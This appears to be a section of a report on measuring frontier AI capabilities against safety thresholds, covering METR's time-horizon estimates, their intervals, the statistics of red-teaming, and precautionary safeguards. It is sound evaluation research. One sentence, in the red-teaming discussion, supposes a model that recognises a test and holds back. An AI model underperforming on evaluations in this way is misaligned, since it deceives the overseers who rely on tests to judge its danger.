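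The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also aims to leave time before a model reaches a threshold. Its early-warning tests have alert levels meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of testing. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework relies on automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, followed by closer investigation. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system met its definition of high capability. Anthropic did essentially the same in its zone of ambiguity.

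The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for several kinds of uncertainty, including improvements after the assessment and tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. It is therefore meant to cover systematic errors as well as sampling error, unlike a margin of k standard errors, but the code does not specify its size.

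Without an agreed margin for uncertainty, two companies can both allow for it and still reach different decisions from the same result, such as the 21 out of 45 problems discussed earlier.

### Measuring the time horizon

Few measures of frontier capability come with a published range of uncertainty. The best known that does is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths:

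$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, α measures the model's capability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p(t) is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). METR estimates the uncertainty by resampling groups of related tasks, individual tasks and runs.

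The curve is well defined only if the model fails often enough on some of the tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has since carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

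A capability estimate can depend on a single task when it is near the upper limit of what the test tasks can measure. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR had first estimated at about 14.5 hours. Becker said that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. If a developer had set a cutoff of 12 hours, that task could have changed whether the model exceeded it.

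The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A model's results on very easy tasks affect the curve's slope, which shifts the point where it crosses 50%, even if that point is at tasks that take many hours. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which could reduce a 12-hour estimate to about 8 hours. Even without this error, the published intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

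### What more tasks achieved

In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old collection to 2.3 times with the new one.

Time horizons grow by repeated doubling, so it makes sense to measure an interval's width in doublings. The interval for Opus 4.5 shrank from 3.5 doublings to 2.1, which is 40% narrower. By the square-root rule, 34% more tasks should have made it only 14% narrower. Doubling the number of long tasks should make it about 33% narrower, which is much closer to the actual change. A five-minute task reveals little about a model with a five-hour horizon, because the model will almost certainly solve it. Most of the information comes from tasks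 the model solves about half the time, which are the hardest for METR to produce.

Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. With the usual four or so attempts per task, 100 such tasks would cost more than $3 million in wages, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

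The new tasks also changed what the horizon measures. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6, so it would have been below a 3-hour cutoff on the old tasks and above it on the new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. A developer that uses a horizon as a cutoff would therefore need to specify the task collection as well as the number of hours.

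By late 2026 the best models had outgrown these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

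Longer tasks reduce the sampling error at the top of the range, but the open-ended ones revealed a validity problem. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a time horizon of a week on tasks with checkable answers and still lack the judgement that research requires. A threshold for automated research needs to cover both, but a time horizon measures only performance on the checkable tasks.

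### Months in the zone

A developer's models pass through the uncertain range over time, as each new model improves on the last. The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans a factor of about 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models take about ten months to cross a range that wide.

| Model | Number of tasks | Estimate | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Time to cross |
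|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 3.5 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.1 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 | 13 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 228 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 10 months |

The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this does not make it the better measurement, given METR's warning about estimates above 16 hours. The ten-month crossing time also depends on the pace of progress. It becomes almost twelve months with METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, and about eight months with its estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024. The uncertain zone defined earlier, with acceptance between 5% and 95%, is a little narrower than a 95% interval and would last about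 eight months at 3.6 months per doubling.

Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 between February and November 2026. Errors in measuring their capabilities would not be independent, because METR tests every model on largely the same tasks. If those tasks are too easy, every model looks more capable than it is and the developer appears to reach the cutoff too early, or too late if the tasks are too hard. Given the interval for Mythos Preview, the crossing date could be wrong by about five months in either direction.

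Four times as many tasks of the right length would halve this error. But the right length doubles every 3.6 months, so a collection that is adequate now will be too easy within a year unless METR keeps adding longer tasks.

### Ruling a capability out

A developer that wants to proceed without stronger safeguards has to show that its model lacks a capability. The simplest evidence is a series of failures. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures do not exclude with 95% confidence:

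$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. RAND used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death. The approximation is poor for very small tests, so the table gives exact values.

| Independent trials | Highest rate not excluded, no successes | Highest rate not excluded, one success |
|---|---|---|
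| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 38 | 7.6% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The first row shows why METR could not set a reliable upper limit on Mythos Preview's capability. With only five tasks of 16 hours or more, a model would have to fail all five for METR to conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate on such tasks is below 50%. If the model succeeded at even one, METR could not rule out a rate as high as 66%. Running each task more often would not help much, because there would still be only five independent tasks.

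METR (2026) also could not establish an upper limit for the next model, Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026, it gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a limit quickly, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the general trend, some information from Anthropic and mistakes it noticed, such as misreading subtle instructions. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but again thought full automation of AI research unlikely. These are reasonable expert opinions, but no one can read their error rates off an acceptance curve.

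Requiring zero successes also rejects many models that should pass. Suppose the limit is one success in 1,000 attempts and the developer runs 3,000 trials. A model that succeeds at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of passing. Only models far below the limit pass reliably.

*Red-teaming* means attacking a model to find out whether it will do something harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how much a run of harmless responses changes the odds between two possible harm rates. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 harmless responses in a row halve the odds in favour of the higher rate, and 458 reduce them tenfold. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to produce either result. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless responses reduce the odds by only 23%.

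Even 100,000 trials without a harmful result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The paper found eight sets of tests adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. In such cases, it suggests that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for ever larger sets of prompts.

Stronger attacks are one alternative to running more ordinary prompts. Suppose a skilled team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed attempt then divides the odds of danger by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed 90% of the time against a safe model, its failure would not change the odds. The calculation therefore needs both success rates, but developers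 rarely have a known dangerous model on which to measure the first. Either method would also make a model look safer than it is if the model recognised the test and held back.

A developer that wants to know which tasks a model completes 99% of the time has to detect failures that occur in about one task in a hundred. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon (the longest task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time) would come out as zero.

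### Precaution and what outsiders learn from it

Applying safeguards before a model has clearly crossed a threshold makes sense when failing to safeguard a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a safe one. At the ratio of 19 to 1 used earlier, a developer should apply safeguards once the chance of danger exceeds 5%. In biology the true ratio could be much higher, since the first error could contribute to a mass-casualty attack and the second mostly means that the model refuses some legitimate questions.

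Rising capabilities strengthen this argument. A developer that applies safeguards too early usually just takes on their cost up to a year before a later model crosses the threshold, whereas a factory that rejects an adequate process may lose that business for good. Anthropic first used its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 and found them feasible at reasonable cost.

A precautionary decision gives outsiders little information. If a company acts at a 5% chance of danger, its announcement shows only that it puts the chance at 5% or more. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but says its own uncertainty made the case weak. A second company with the same evidence and a smaller safety margin would announce nothing, so comparing announcements would partly measure how cautious each company is.

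Precaution is also harder to maintain at higher thresholds. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". A developer that had to meet that standard at the first sign of danger might have to stop work for the roughly ten months it spends in the zone near the cutoff, while its competitors continued. Anthropic gives the ambiguity of its thresholds as one of three reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations unilaterally.

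Anthropic's policy still has yes/no thresholds. The company must obtain a full external review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and near the cutoff it could defend either answer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review either way, which reduces the damage from a wrong answer. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder versions of the same measures, which would make any single decision matter less.

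A company can keep a low trigger for its own safeguards and still inform outsiders if it publishes the estimate and its range along with the decision. METR's assessment informed outsiders in November 2026, even though most of the key evidence was redacted. Anthropic had not announced that it had crossed the threshold, but an estimate of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts. They all now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.
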